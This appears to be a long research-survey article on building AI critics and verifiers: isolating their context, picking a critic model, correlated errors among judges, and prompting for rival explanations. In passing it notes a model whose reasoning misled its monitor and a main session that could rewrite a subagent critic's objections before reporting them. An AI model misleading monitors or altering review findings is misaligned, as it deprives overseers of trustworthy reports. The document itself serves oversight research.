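| Task and measure | Draft alone | Joint | Factored | Factored, with comparison |
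| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists from Wikidata, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | not tested |
| Biographies, factual score out of 100 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks, but in the biographies it added only 2.9 points, while the explicit comparison added 7.7. A simpler two-step form, which hid the draft but answered all the questions together, scored 0.36 on the Wikidata lists, slightly better than the factored form. Separating the questions from each other therefore seems to matter less than separating them from the draft. The two-step form reduced wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38.

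The wording of the questions also mattered. In the factored form, open questions gave a precision of 0.22, and yes/no questions that contained the claim gave 0.19. The difference is small, but a question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" can easily undo the isolation, because it puts the draft's claim back into a prompt from which the researchers had removed the draft.

Later tests are less encouraging. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested Chain-of-Verification on four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with questions about chemical compounds. The models answered their own checking questions independently but could not look anything up. Error rates changed little, going from 21.7% to 18.8% for molecular formulas and from 5.8% to 6.0% for crystal structures.

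*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested hiding the answer altogether. Six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images, then checked their own answers in a fresh context. They accepted 71% of their wrong answers. When a model instead solved the question again without seeing its earlier answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. Only about 8% of the new answers were right. Hiding the answer made the check worse than showing it, because agreement between the two answers counted as confirmation.

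These results are consistent with each other if hiding the answer only prevents copying. Llama's long lists were about 17% correct, but it answered about 70% of single questions about the listed people correctly, so it had knowledge it wasn't using. The chemistry models had never learned the rarer formulas, and the medical models faced the same hard question twice.

Jin and colleagues got better results by hiding the answer and changing the question. In their method, MirageCheck, one call produces a rival answer, and the model then reduces the disagreement to the smallest visible difference between the two answers. A new call checks the image for that difference without seeing either answer. After it records what it sees, another call decides which answer the observation supports. Across the datasets, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative.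 The design is worth copying, but these particular critics remain poor. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, was only 61%, where guessing would score 50%.

### Source data

Withholding source data does more harm than withholding anything else on the list. In the same chemistry experiment, Polat and colleagues also checked each claim against reference databases and gave the model the correct value whenever a check failed. This cut the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the two weaker models, because GPT-5.5 already made almost no errors.

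The choice of data can still pass the generator's view on to the critic. Xiao and Yu found that an agent that starts from a wrong hypothesis may never open the documents that contradict it. A critic that receives only the documents the agent collected would then see one-sided evidence, so it should have the whole dataset or be able to run its own search.

A critic given data also needs an explanation of what the data measures. When Polat and colleagues checked claims about band gaps, an electrical property of materials, the program flagged 116 errors. In 107 of those cases the model was right, because it had given measured values while the database held computed ones, which run lower. A critic told the units and conventions behind the data would avoid such false alarms.

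### The generator's reasoning

Most arguments for a separate critic start with withholding the generator's reasoning from it. The preprint *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a fresh instance has no earlier argument to stay consistent with, so its errors should overlap less with the generator's, although blind spots from training remain. Mythos 5 provides a practical example, since its reasoning misled the monitor.

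But the best recent evidence on code review suggests that a critic can find more when it sees how the code was written. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 339 programs that coding agents had written for 113 tasks, along with each agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, commands and test results. A separate reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, examined the code with or without this record. Mean recall was 23.0% without it and 25.9% with all of it, though the full record helped in only four of six set-ups. A shorter version built from the messages raised recall to 29.0%, and an organised map with links to the evidence raised it to 30.4%.

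In one case, the record helped a reviewer find an agent's false assumption. The agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into objects. Developers can register functions, called hooks, to customise the conversion, and the agent wrote that its new code would still call them. After reading this message, the reviewer tested the claim by registering a hook that always returned 999 and running the old and new code on the same input. The old code returned 999 and the new code returned 1, so the agent was wrong.

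This result calls for caution, partly because the measure was recall, which ignores false alarms. A model wrote the list of errors by comparing each program with a reference solution, so some of the listed errors may be harmless differences. The trajectory also includes the user's request, which may account for part of the gain.

Guo and colleagues found no such benefit from raw records. The full record did not give any of their six reviewers the best balance between catching faulty patches and rejecting good ones, and one reviewer, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, caught only 17% of omissions with it. The difference may well be because their reviewers were older models that could only read, whereas the reviewer in the cattrs case could run code. A reviewer that can run code can test the assumptions in the generator's reasoning instead of having to decide whether to believe them.

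Guo and colleagues call the agent's summary, its reasoning and even the test output in its log "testimony", and distinguish it from checks that the reviewer's side has run. This distinction suggests a compromise in which the critic first works without the reasoning, then receives the generator's assumptions, without the arguments for them, as claims to test. Test results count as evidence only after someone has run the tests again.

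### Confidence, names and earlier verdicts

Surrounding text can sway a critic even when it contains nothing about the substance. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable. They kept the code the same and varied only the description of its author, the wording of the task or the reported result of an earlier check. All eight models changed some of their verdicts, and the wording of the task had the largest effect on average. Precision hardly changed, so the text made models more or less likely to object without making them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The models had only ten words to explain each verdict. A critic with more room might be swayed less, but that is a guess.

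Withholding the author's name from the critic has almost no downside. If a particular model has a known weakness, such as inventing references, the user can tell the critic to check the references without naming the model.

Stated confidence is a little more useful because it may show where the generator had doubts, but it is not very reliable. In the chemistry experiment, models that gave their confidence after answering reported an average confidence of 87% and were right 83% of the time. The gap was larger at particular levels of confidence. The user can check low-confidence claims first without showing the critic the confidence figures.

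It is harder to decide whether the critic should see earlier reviews. A critic that cannot see them may repeat old objections and cannot tell whether somebody fixed the problem. But Song's results were worst when the reviewer could see its first review, and an earlier verdict was one of the things that influenced the models in the study by Shahriar and colleagues. Approvals are the least useful part of a review to pass on. If a reviewer accepts 71% of wrong answers, as the medical models did, its approval can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/0.71, or about 1.4. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* also notes that repeated approvals from reviewers with the same blind spots add little, because they are largely the same evidence counted again.

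It is better to run each review blind and merge the objections afterwards. A new reviewer can have a different job without seeing what the last one wrote. Song's own paper went through this process. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, mostly in its numbers and structure. After the corrections, another session focused on the references and found ten more problems, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. A critic checking a repair, however, does need to see the old objection. The verifier in *Colombo* (2026), an automated research system, attaches each review to the version it examined, so that an approval does not carry over to later changes.

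### Reviewers in current tools

Current coding agents already provide separate contexts. Claude Code has an Agent tool that starts a subagent, a separate model session that carries over nothing from the main conversation. Song used it for the experiment. Two terminal agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI, have a review mode that starts from the code change and the repository. Luo and colleagues, who include Microsoft and GitHub staff, used both.

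A critic with a separate context can still see the author's description of the work. As Shahriar and colleagues describe, the review tool PR-Agent puts the contributor's title, branch name and description into the prompt beside the code, and CodeRabbit adds commit messages. If an agent wrote the change, it probably wrote this text too.

Research and analysis systems divide the work in similar ways. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), each code review uses a new reviewer with a clean context, which compares the code with the task description and the researcher's requirements. A separate logic reviewer examines the researcher's statements and can open the files they mention. *The Monday Morning Agent* (Ismay and Smith, 2026) pairs an analyst that tests a claim about football with a second agent that reviews the evidence, numbers, wording and limits of scope. The second agent also flags results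 that the analyst counted correctly but misdescribed.

Song's excluded run is relevant to anyone using subagents, because the main session both writes the critic's instructions and reports the critic's findings to the user. Isolating the critic at the start is of little use if the main session then rewrites the critic's objections, so the raw reply should go straight into a file.

### A worked specification

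Suppose servers at four sites have been crashing since March. An agent has studied the logs and written a report attributing the crashes to a new database driver. The critic works in three calls, each with a fresh context. In the first, it receives the request and the data and looks for possible causes without seeing the report. In the second, it also receives the report's claims, and in the third, it receives the agent's assumptions.

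| Item | What the critic receives | What stays out | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The user's own messages, including "cover all four sites" | "I bet it's the driver" | The critic needs the requirements, but a guess would steer its search |
| Output | Nothing in the first call; then each claim as a plain sentence, followed by the report | The executive summary, and words such as "clearly" | The first call can find causes that the report never considered |
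| Data | Logs and installation records for every server, with time zones and known gaps | The agent's filtered extract | The extract may contain only servers with the new driver |
| Analysis code | The script, without comments until the last call | Notes such as "driver confirmed as cause" | The critic should read what the code does |
| Test results | The commands, and output from a new run | "All checks passed" | The agent's own account is testimony |
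| Reasoning | In the last call only, a list of assumptions | The arguments for them | Assumptions are leads to test |
| Confidence, author, earlier reviews | Nothing | All of it | They affect the critic's willingness to object more than its accuracy |

The user can skip the first call for an essay or a program, because neither has a separate conclusion to hide. The three calls also cost more than one, which may not be worthwhile for minor work.

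Even with this list, the critic can still find out that the agent blamed the driver. File names are the most obvious source, since a name like "driver_fault_final.csv" gives away the conclusion before the critic reads any data. Column names, chart titles, branch names and commit messages can do the same. If the critic can browse the agent's working folder, it may also find notes or an old draft. The safest method is to copy the listed items into an empty folder under neutral names and keep a record of the original names, so that the user can trace each objection. Renaming can break a script that expects the old names, so it's worth running the copy once before the review.

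Summaries are harder to clean because the framing lies in what they omit. If the agent writes the critic's brief, it may describe the task as "check whether the driver analysis is correct", which leaves out the possibility of a failing power supply. A fixed template filled with the user's words avoids this. Tests can have the same problem, since an agent that misunderstood the requirement will write tests based on that misunderstanding, so Guo and colleagues had a separate generator write the tests for their reviewers.

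Comments need more judgment. In the first two calls they mostly repeat what the agent believed. But if the user will keep the script, a false comment is itself an error that someone has to check, so in the table the critic gets the comments back at the end.

A quick way to check for leaks is to give a fresh call only the file names, column headings and instructions, and ask what the agent concluded. If the reply names the driver, the package needs more cleaning.

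## Choosing which model acts as critic

A clean folder with neutral file names hides the generator's argument from the critic. But if the critic is the same model, it learned the same things in training, including the same errors, so it can repeat the generator's mistake without having seen it.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open models answered each of 529 questions about 350 times. Across questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from two different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging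 could have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. The models were fairly small and ran without thinking mode, and an estimate leaves little to check. Still, asking the same model again was clearly a poor substitute for asking a different one.

### What a shared error costs

Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A critic accepts or rejects each answer and makes the wrong decision on 20 of the 100. If its errors are unrelated to the generator's, it errs on 20% of the wrong answers, so it accepts 4 and catches 16. If it errs on 60% of them, it accepts 12 and catches 8, even though its overall accuracy is the same. In the second case the two models have correlated errors, meaning that they err on the same items more often than chance predicts. Because both err on 20% of items, the correlation is:

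correlation = (0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

Here 0.12 is the share of items on which both err, and 0.20 × 0.20 is the share that chance alone would produce.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right answers disputed | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Objections that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 94% | 86% |

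The correlated critic catches half as many errors as the other critic, but it also disputes half as many right answers, so its objections are just as reliable. Its approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Before the review, 80% of the answers were right. Among the answers the correlated critic approves, 86% are right, compared with 94% for the other critic.

A critic that works out its own answer can expose an error even when it is also wrong, because the judge will see a disagreement if the two wrong answers differ. A wrong answer goes unflagged only if the critic accepts it or reaches the same wrong answer. If the critic's answer matches the generator's on 60% of the 12 shared errors, about 7 would go unflagged and the other 5 would show up as disagreements.

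### Whether stronger models err more alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

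Some of this agreement occurs because certain wrong options would tempt almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. On average, pairs of models still shared more errors than expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues also found that two models agreed on errors more often when they had the same developer, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Agreement also rose with accuracy, even after they accounted for the developer. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement.

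Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of questions, so simple agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

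Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 therefore means the two models are no more similar than their accuracy explains.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

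In one experiment, nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that would make the same mistake as the model it is marking is unlikely to catch it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

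Both studies used older models, but the pattern also appears in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56 on average. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20.

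The correlation of 0.56 may be somewhat too high. At 92% accuracy, each model makes only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs, and every mistake in the answer key counts as an error for all the models that answered correctly. In the weaker group, reversing up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation, but a group with few real errors would be more sensitive to wrong labels.

### Another version or another developer

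The critic could be another version of the model from the same developer. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and a study by Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared error correlations within and across model families. Kohli tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops.

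| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The benefit of choosing a critic from a different developer ranges from substantial to none. In Kohli's study, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar at 0.60. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found no clear effect of model family, although they found a large gap between repeating one model and using two. Using a different model may therefore matter more than which developer made it.

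In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as checkers and found a clearer ranking. Each checker saw only the question and the answer. The researchers measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, the gain is 14 points for the independent critic and 6 for the correlated one. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families.

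Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers when the answers were their own. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained least from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 answers and 73% of DeepSeek answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The comparison is biased towards cross-family checking in one respect. A strong model checking itself handles only a strong model's errors, while in the cross-family tests it also checks much weaker models, whose errors are probably easier to spot. But even among pairs from different families, gains were smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

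Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. On those questions, giving the critic access to a source is likely to help more than changing the model.

### A critic trained to verify

Training a model specifically to verify might make it both more accurate and less like the generator, but there is little evidence here on whether it does. Hossain and colleagues trained three small open models as judges with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.0%, and the error correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so these results are weak evidence of what more extensive training would do.

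A critic's base model probably affects which errors it makes. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model, with only the random seed changed, had errors that correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A verifier built on the generator's own base model may therefore share many of the generator's blind spots. Anyone considering such a verifier should test it on the generator's natural errors rather than planted ones.

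### Different or able

The available critic that differs most from the model it checks is often a weak one. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and small open models were almost uncorrelated (0.07). The next table uses the average accuracies and correlations from their study to estimate how each kind of critic would handle 100 answers from a frontier model, 8 of them wrong.

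| Critic | Errors caught | Right answers disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another frontier model (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | about 3 of 8 | about 3 of 92 |
| Small open model (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) | about 4 of 8 | about 30 of 92 |

The small model catches one more error but raises 27 more false alarms. That could be acceptable if a program can test every objection automatically, though checking them by hand would soon exhaust a human judge.

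In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added reviewers from other developers to the earlier experiment on 30 artifacts by Claude Opus 4.6. When all reviewers saw only the artifact, F1 was 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, 32.1% for GPT-5.4, 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27.0% for the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the other models' scores differed significantly from Claude's.

The difference was larger for pairs of reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it differed from Claude. The mismatch between English reviews and a Korean error list also affects this comparison, so the true gain from mixing is probably smaller than 14 points.

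A critic from a second developer can add less than it appears to. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes two model families reviewing the same code, each finding problems that the other missed. It warns against calling this a family effect, since nobody had run one family twice for comparison. In Song's repeated runs, two Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors they found, and a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46%, so another Claude session would also have found many new errors.

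A reviewer from another developer can also raise objections because of gaps in its knowledge. Song classified 187 of 1,995 false alarms this way, and in 136 of these, the objection was that a tool or feature associated with the generator did not exist. Including current documentation in the critic's package should prevent many of these objections.

Which model reviews which can matter more than whether the two come from different developers. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each review programs written by itself and by the other, then counted how many programs went from failing to passing and how many went from passing to failing.

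| Writer | Reviewer | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Claude wrote better programs than GPT-5.5, but its programs were significantly worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them than when they had no review. GPT-5.5 benefited from review by either model, and Claude's reviews helped modestly more than GPT-5.5's reviews of its own work.

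On some tasks, no available model is a good enough critic. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten current models reviewed matched pairs of right and wrong implementations of the same request. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. The ten models could tell the right implementation from the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of pairs. Switching to a model from another developer mostly changed how readily the critic objected, so a test that counts only the errors caught would make the stricter models look more skilled than they are.

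I think ability should be the first consideration when choosing a critic. The best choice is a model from another developer that is about as good as the generator at the task. If no such model is available, the generator's own model in a fresh context is usually a better critic than a weak model from another developer. A user with 100 or 200 past cases with known answers can test each candidate by counting how many of the generator's errors it catches and how many right answers it disputes.

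Without such cases, Tieman and Markou's method offers a rough guide to similarity. They compressed models' replies to open-ended prompts, separately and in pairs, because replies with shared patterns compress better together. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. The link between similarity and shared failure was modest once they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and the method does not measure how good a critic is.

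### What agreement is worth

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* gives a formal argument that agreement between correlated models is weak evidence. Suppose the critic's verdict depends only on the answer and on whether the question falls into a blind spot the critic shares with the generator. The verdict then provides no more information about whether the answer is right than knowing whether the question falls into that blind spot.

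The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends mainly on the assumption, which rules out the critic noticing the particular error. Finding such errors is the critic's whole purpose. The preprint accepts that running tests or consulting a source breaks the assumption. Real critics fall somewhere between these two cases. In the example with 100 answers, approval multiplies the odds by 4 if the critic's errors are independent and by 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5, so approval from a critic with correlated errors still provides weak evidence.

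So the same model in a fresh context is worth running mainly for its objections, which are no less reliable in that example. It is most promising when the mistake probably came from the conversation, as with Mythos 5, or was a slip the model would not make every time. Shared training also matters less when the critic can run code or query the data, because the result then comes from outside the model. The same model is a poor choice for confirming a fact or an estimate from memory, and its approval is not a good reason to skip another check.

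### Several critics

Averaging the verdicts of several critics removes less noise than their number suggests. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as n correlated ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The first five judges provided 90% of what all nine did.

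Other panels gave similar results. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and in *RoPoLL* (2026) the limit was between 1.4 and 2.0, depending on the dataset. Hossain and colleagues' panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was worth 1.4. Kohli tested changes to the prompt, which are an easy way to add voters. Rewording it left the correlation unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

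Judges can therefore all agree and still be wrong. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, whereas only about 0.02% would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. The task exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people often disagree about these sentences and "wrong" means contradicting the majority of 100 annotators. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

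However, a panel with a higher effective vote count is not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small open ones into a panel with 3.8 effective votes. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the trio with 1.4 effective votes. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the full panel, but identifying the best judge requires known answers.

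Majority voting is also the wrong way to combine critics that list errors, because it discards errors that only one critic found, and finding those is the main reason to add a critic. Merging the lists keeps those errors, along with every critic's false alarms. Returns still fall quickly as critics are added. When Song added Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude and GPT-5.4, the share of planted errors found rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%. After two able critics, the next call is probably better used to test their objections than to get a third opinion.

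## Getting the critic to propose rival explanations

How much there is to test depends on what the user asks the critic to produce. For the report that blames a new database driver for server crashes, a user might make any of these requests:

- "Find faults with this report." The critic may answer that the sample is small and that correlation doesn't prove causation. Both remarks hold whether or not the driver is to blame.
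- "Argue the opposite." The critic builds a case that the driver did not cause the crashes. The case leaves open what did, so it gives no idea of what the logs should show if it is right.
- "Name other explanations that fit this evidence, and say what each predicts." The critic may suggest an ageing power supply. Crashes should then cluster on machines that share it, whichever driver they run, and should continue after someone removes the new driver.

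Only the request for other explanations reliably gives the user something to look up. "The driver did not do it" gives a result no definite probability, because that probability is an average over everything else that might have happened:

p(result if the claim is false) = sum over all rivals of p(rival if the claim is false) × p(result if the rival is true)

If a critic names no rivals, none of the terms can be filled in. The Dual-Goal instruction also asks for a description of the alternative. Finding fault without proposing a rival is enough when the fault is concrete, as it often is in code. For example, "This function fails on an empty list" is a prediction that anyone can test by running the function.

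### Techniques developed for people

Psychologists have tried several ways of getting people to take alternatives seriously. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results on whether it deters murder. People in this situation usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing and come away with more extreme views. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did not prevent this. It helped to tell them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. A second experiment found a similar benefit when participants chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality.

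In the death penalty experiment, the instruction changed how people weighed evidence they already had. It did not ask them for a new explanation, so it can't replace a request for rival explanations. It is still useful when a critic has to judge a log extract or a source. For example, the critic can ask whether an extract would be convincing if it cleared the driver.

Assigning someone to disagree is an older idea, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissenters with people playing three versions of devil's advocate. Real dissent led others to produce more and better solutions than any of the three versions did.

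It is unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model, but a critic can at least be left free to agree. A critic instructed to object will do so whether or not the claim is true, so only the content of its objection can count as evidence. A critic that works from the data without seeing the claim could arrive at the same explanation, so its disagreement is informative in itself. This is a reason to begin with a blind call, though no experiment described here compares the two kinds of critic directly.

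Analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA in the 1970s, is the most elaborate of these techniques. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues, then lists the evidence and makes a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. The analyst takes one item at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that is consistent with all of them has no diagnostic value. The analyst then rejects the hypotheses with the most evidence against them and checks how far the conclusion depends on a few key items.

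Intelligence agencies taught analysis of competing hypotheses for decades with little testing, and controlled trials of the method have had mixed results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts recently trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at assessing which information was useful, but its probability judgments were less coherent and slightly less accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not. It found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias and some signs that it increased inconsistency and error. The trained analysts also skipped some steps. Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction in confirmation bias.

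The problem may lie mostly in the final tally. The method largely ignores supporting evidence, and Dhami and colleagues note that its conclusions can differ from those of probability theory when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. Working row by row also encourages analysts to count related items as independent. A critic can avoid both problems by using the matrix only to find rows where the explanations disagree. The trained analysts did better at a similar part of the job.

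### Asking "could you be wrong?"

The simplest prompt borrowed from this research asks the model only whether it could be wrong. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, put this question to ChatGPT-4o after it had answered. In one demonstration, the model had paired "home" and "children" with Sara and "salary" and "career" with John. When questioned, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes. In another, it had answered a multiple-choice question about an invented disease, and after the follow-up it pointed out that the disease appeared to be fictional. In the third, it had described the "too much choice" effect without mentioning a large meta-analysis that put the average effect near zero, and it brought up the controversy when questioned.

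Hills got consistent results across more than ten runs of each example and reports similar results from three other models. So the models had relevant knowledge that their first answers left out, and a simple question retrieved it.

These are demonstrations, however, and each starts from an answer with a known flaw. Hills did not ask the question after a set of sound answers, so we can't tell how often the model would have rejected those too. Hills asked it in the same chat, with the first answer still in the context. The question is also a request for faults. The replies sometimes include alternatives, but the question does not cover what would distinguish them from the original answer.

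### Diagnosis by discussion

Medicine is a good field for studying rival explanations because doctors already use a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the same symptoms. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations*, an early and much-cited experiment with language models, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave four GPT-4 Turbo agents 16 cases that doctors had first misdiagnosed. One agent played a junior doctor who made the first diagnosis. A second played devil's advocate, looking for inconsistencies and arguing for alternatives. A third played a senior doctor who pointed out cognitive biases, and a recorder summarised the discussion.

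Ke and colleagues ran each case five times, for a total of 80 runs. The first diagnosis was wrong in every run. After the discussion, the junior doctor's leading diagnosis was right in 57 runs (71.3%), and one of its top two was right in 64 (80%). The case-by-case results in the same preprint add up to 52 correct leading diagnoses (65%), so the 71.3% figure may be slightly too high.

The 0% accuracy of the first answers needs more explanation than the 71.3% accuracy of the final ones. Ke and colleagues chose cases in which the early findings had misled real doctors, and they removed everything learned after the first diagnosis. They also told the first agent to make swift assumptions and be open to feedback. Both instructions would widen the gap between the first and final answers.

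In the journal version, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024), three doctors who read the same cases put the right diagnosis first in 13 of 48 attempts (27%). A correct first answer was therefore possible with this selection of cases, and the instruction to be hasty probably accounts for some of the model's score of zero. Nobody ran the same model with a neutral prompt, so we don't know how much.

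The journal version also compared three teams. The final diagnosis was right in 64% of runs with three agents, 69% with an added specialist, and 76% when the fourth agent played a senior doctor who discussed biases. These differences come from 16 cases and could be due to chance.

All the agents shared one conversation, so the devil's advocate had read the diagnosis it was challenging. The experiment shows that GPT-4 Turbo could often name the right disease once something prompted it to look for alternatives, but it did not test whether an isolated devil's advocate would have done better. Fifteen of the cases were published reports that the model may have seen in training, but the system also solved the single unpublished case in all five runs.

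### When one finding changes the answer

A harder test is whether a model notices the one finding that separates two similar diseases. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 5,383 pairs of almost identical cases. The second case in each pair replaces key evidence so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, a fast pulse and low blood oxygen, and a relative has had a collapsed lung. In the original case, the patient has had a collapsed lung before too, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The altered case replaces this history with an earlier blood clot in a deep vein, and the correct diagnosis becomes a clot in the lung.

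Chen and colleagues counted how often a model that had solved the original case repeated its diagnosis for the altered one. GPT-5 did so 52% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%. GPT-5 got both cases right in only 16% of pairs. In more than a third of the errors examined, it never mentioned the decisive finding in its reasoning.

These models are no longer current, and the cases are artificial. Chen and colleagues picked pairs of diseases that were almost equally likely on the original findings, so low scores are unsurprising. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and accepted 96% of them.

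Letting agents discuss the cases did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues ran two existing multi-agent systems, MDAgent and DyLAN, on the model Qwen3-32B. Accuracy on the original cases fell from 40% for the model alone to 30% and 32%. Chen and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their figures don't quite support this. Both systems were less accurate than the model alone, but they repeated the old diagnosis slightly less often, at 40% and 42% against 43%. The agents in these systems exchange views, so this result is also about challengers that are not isolated.

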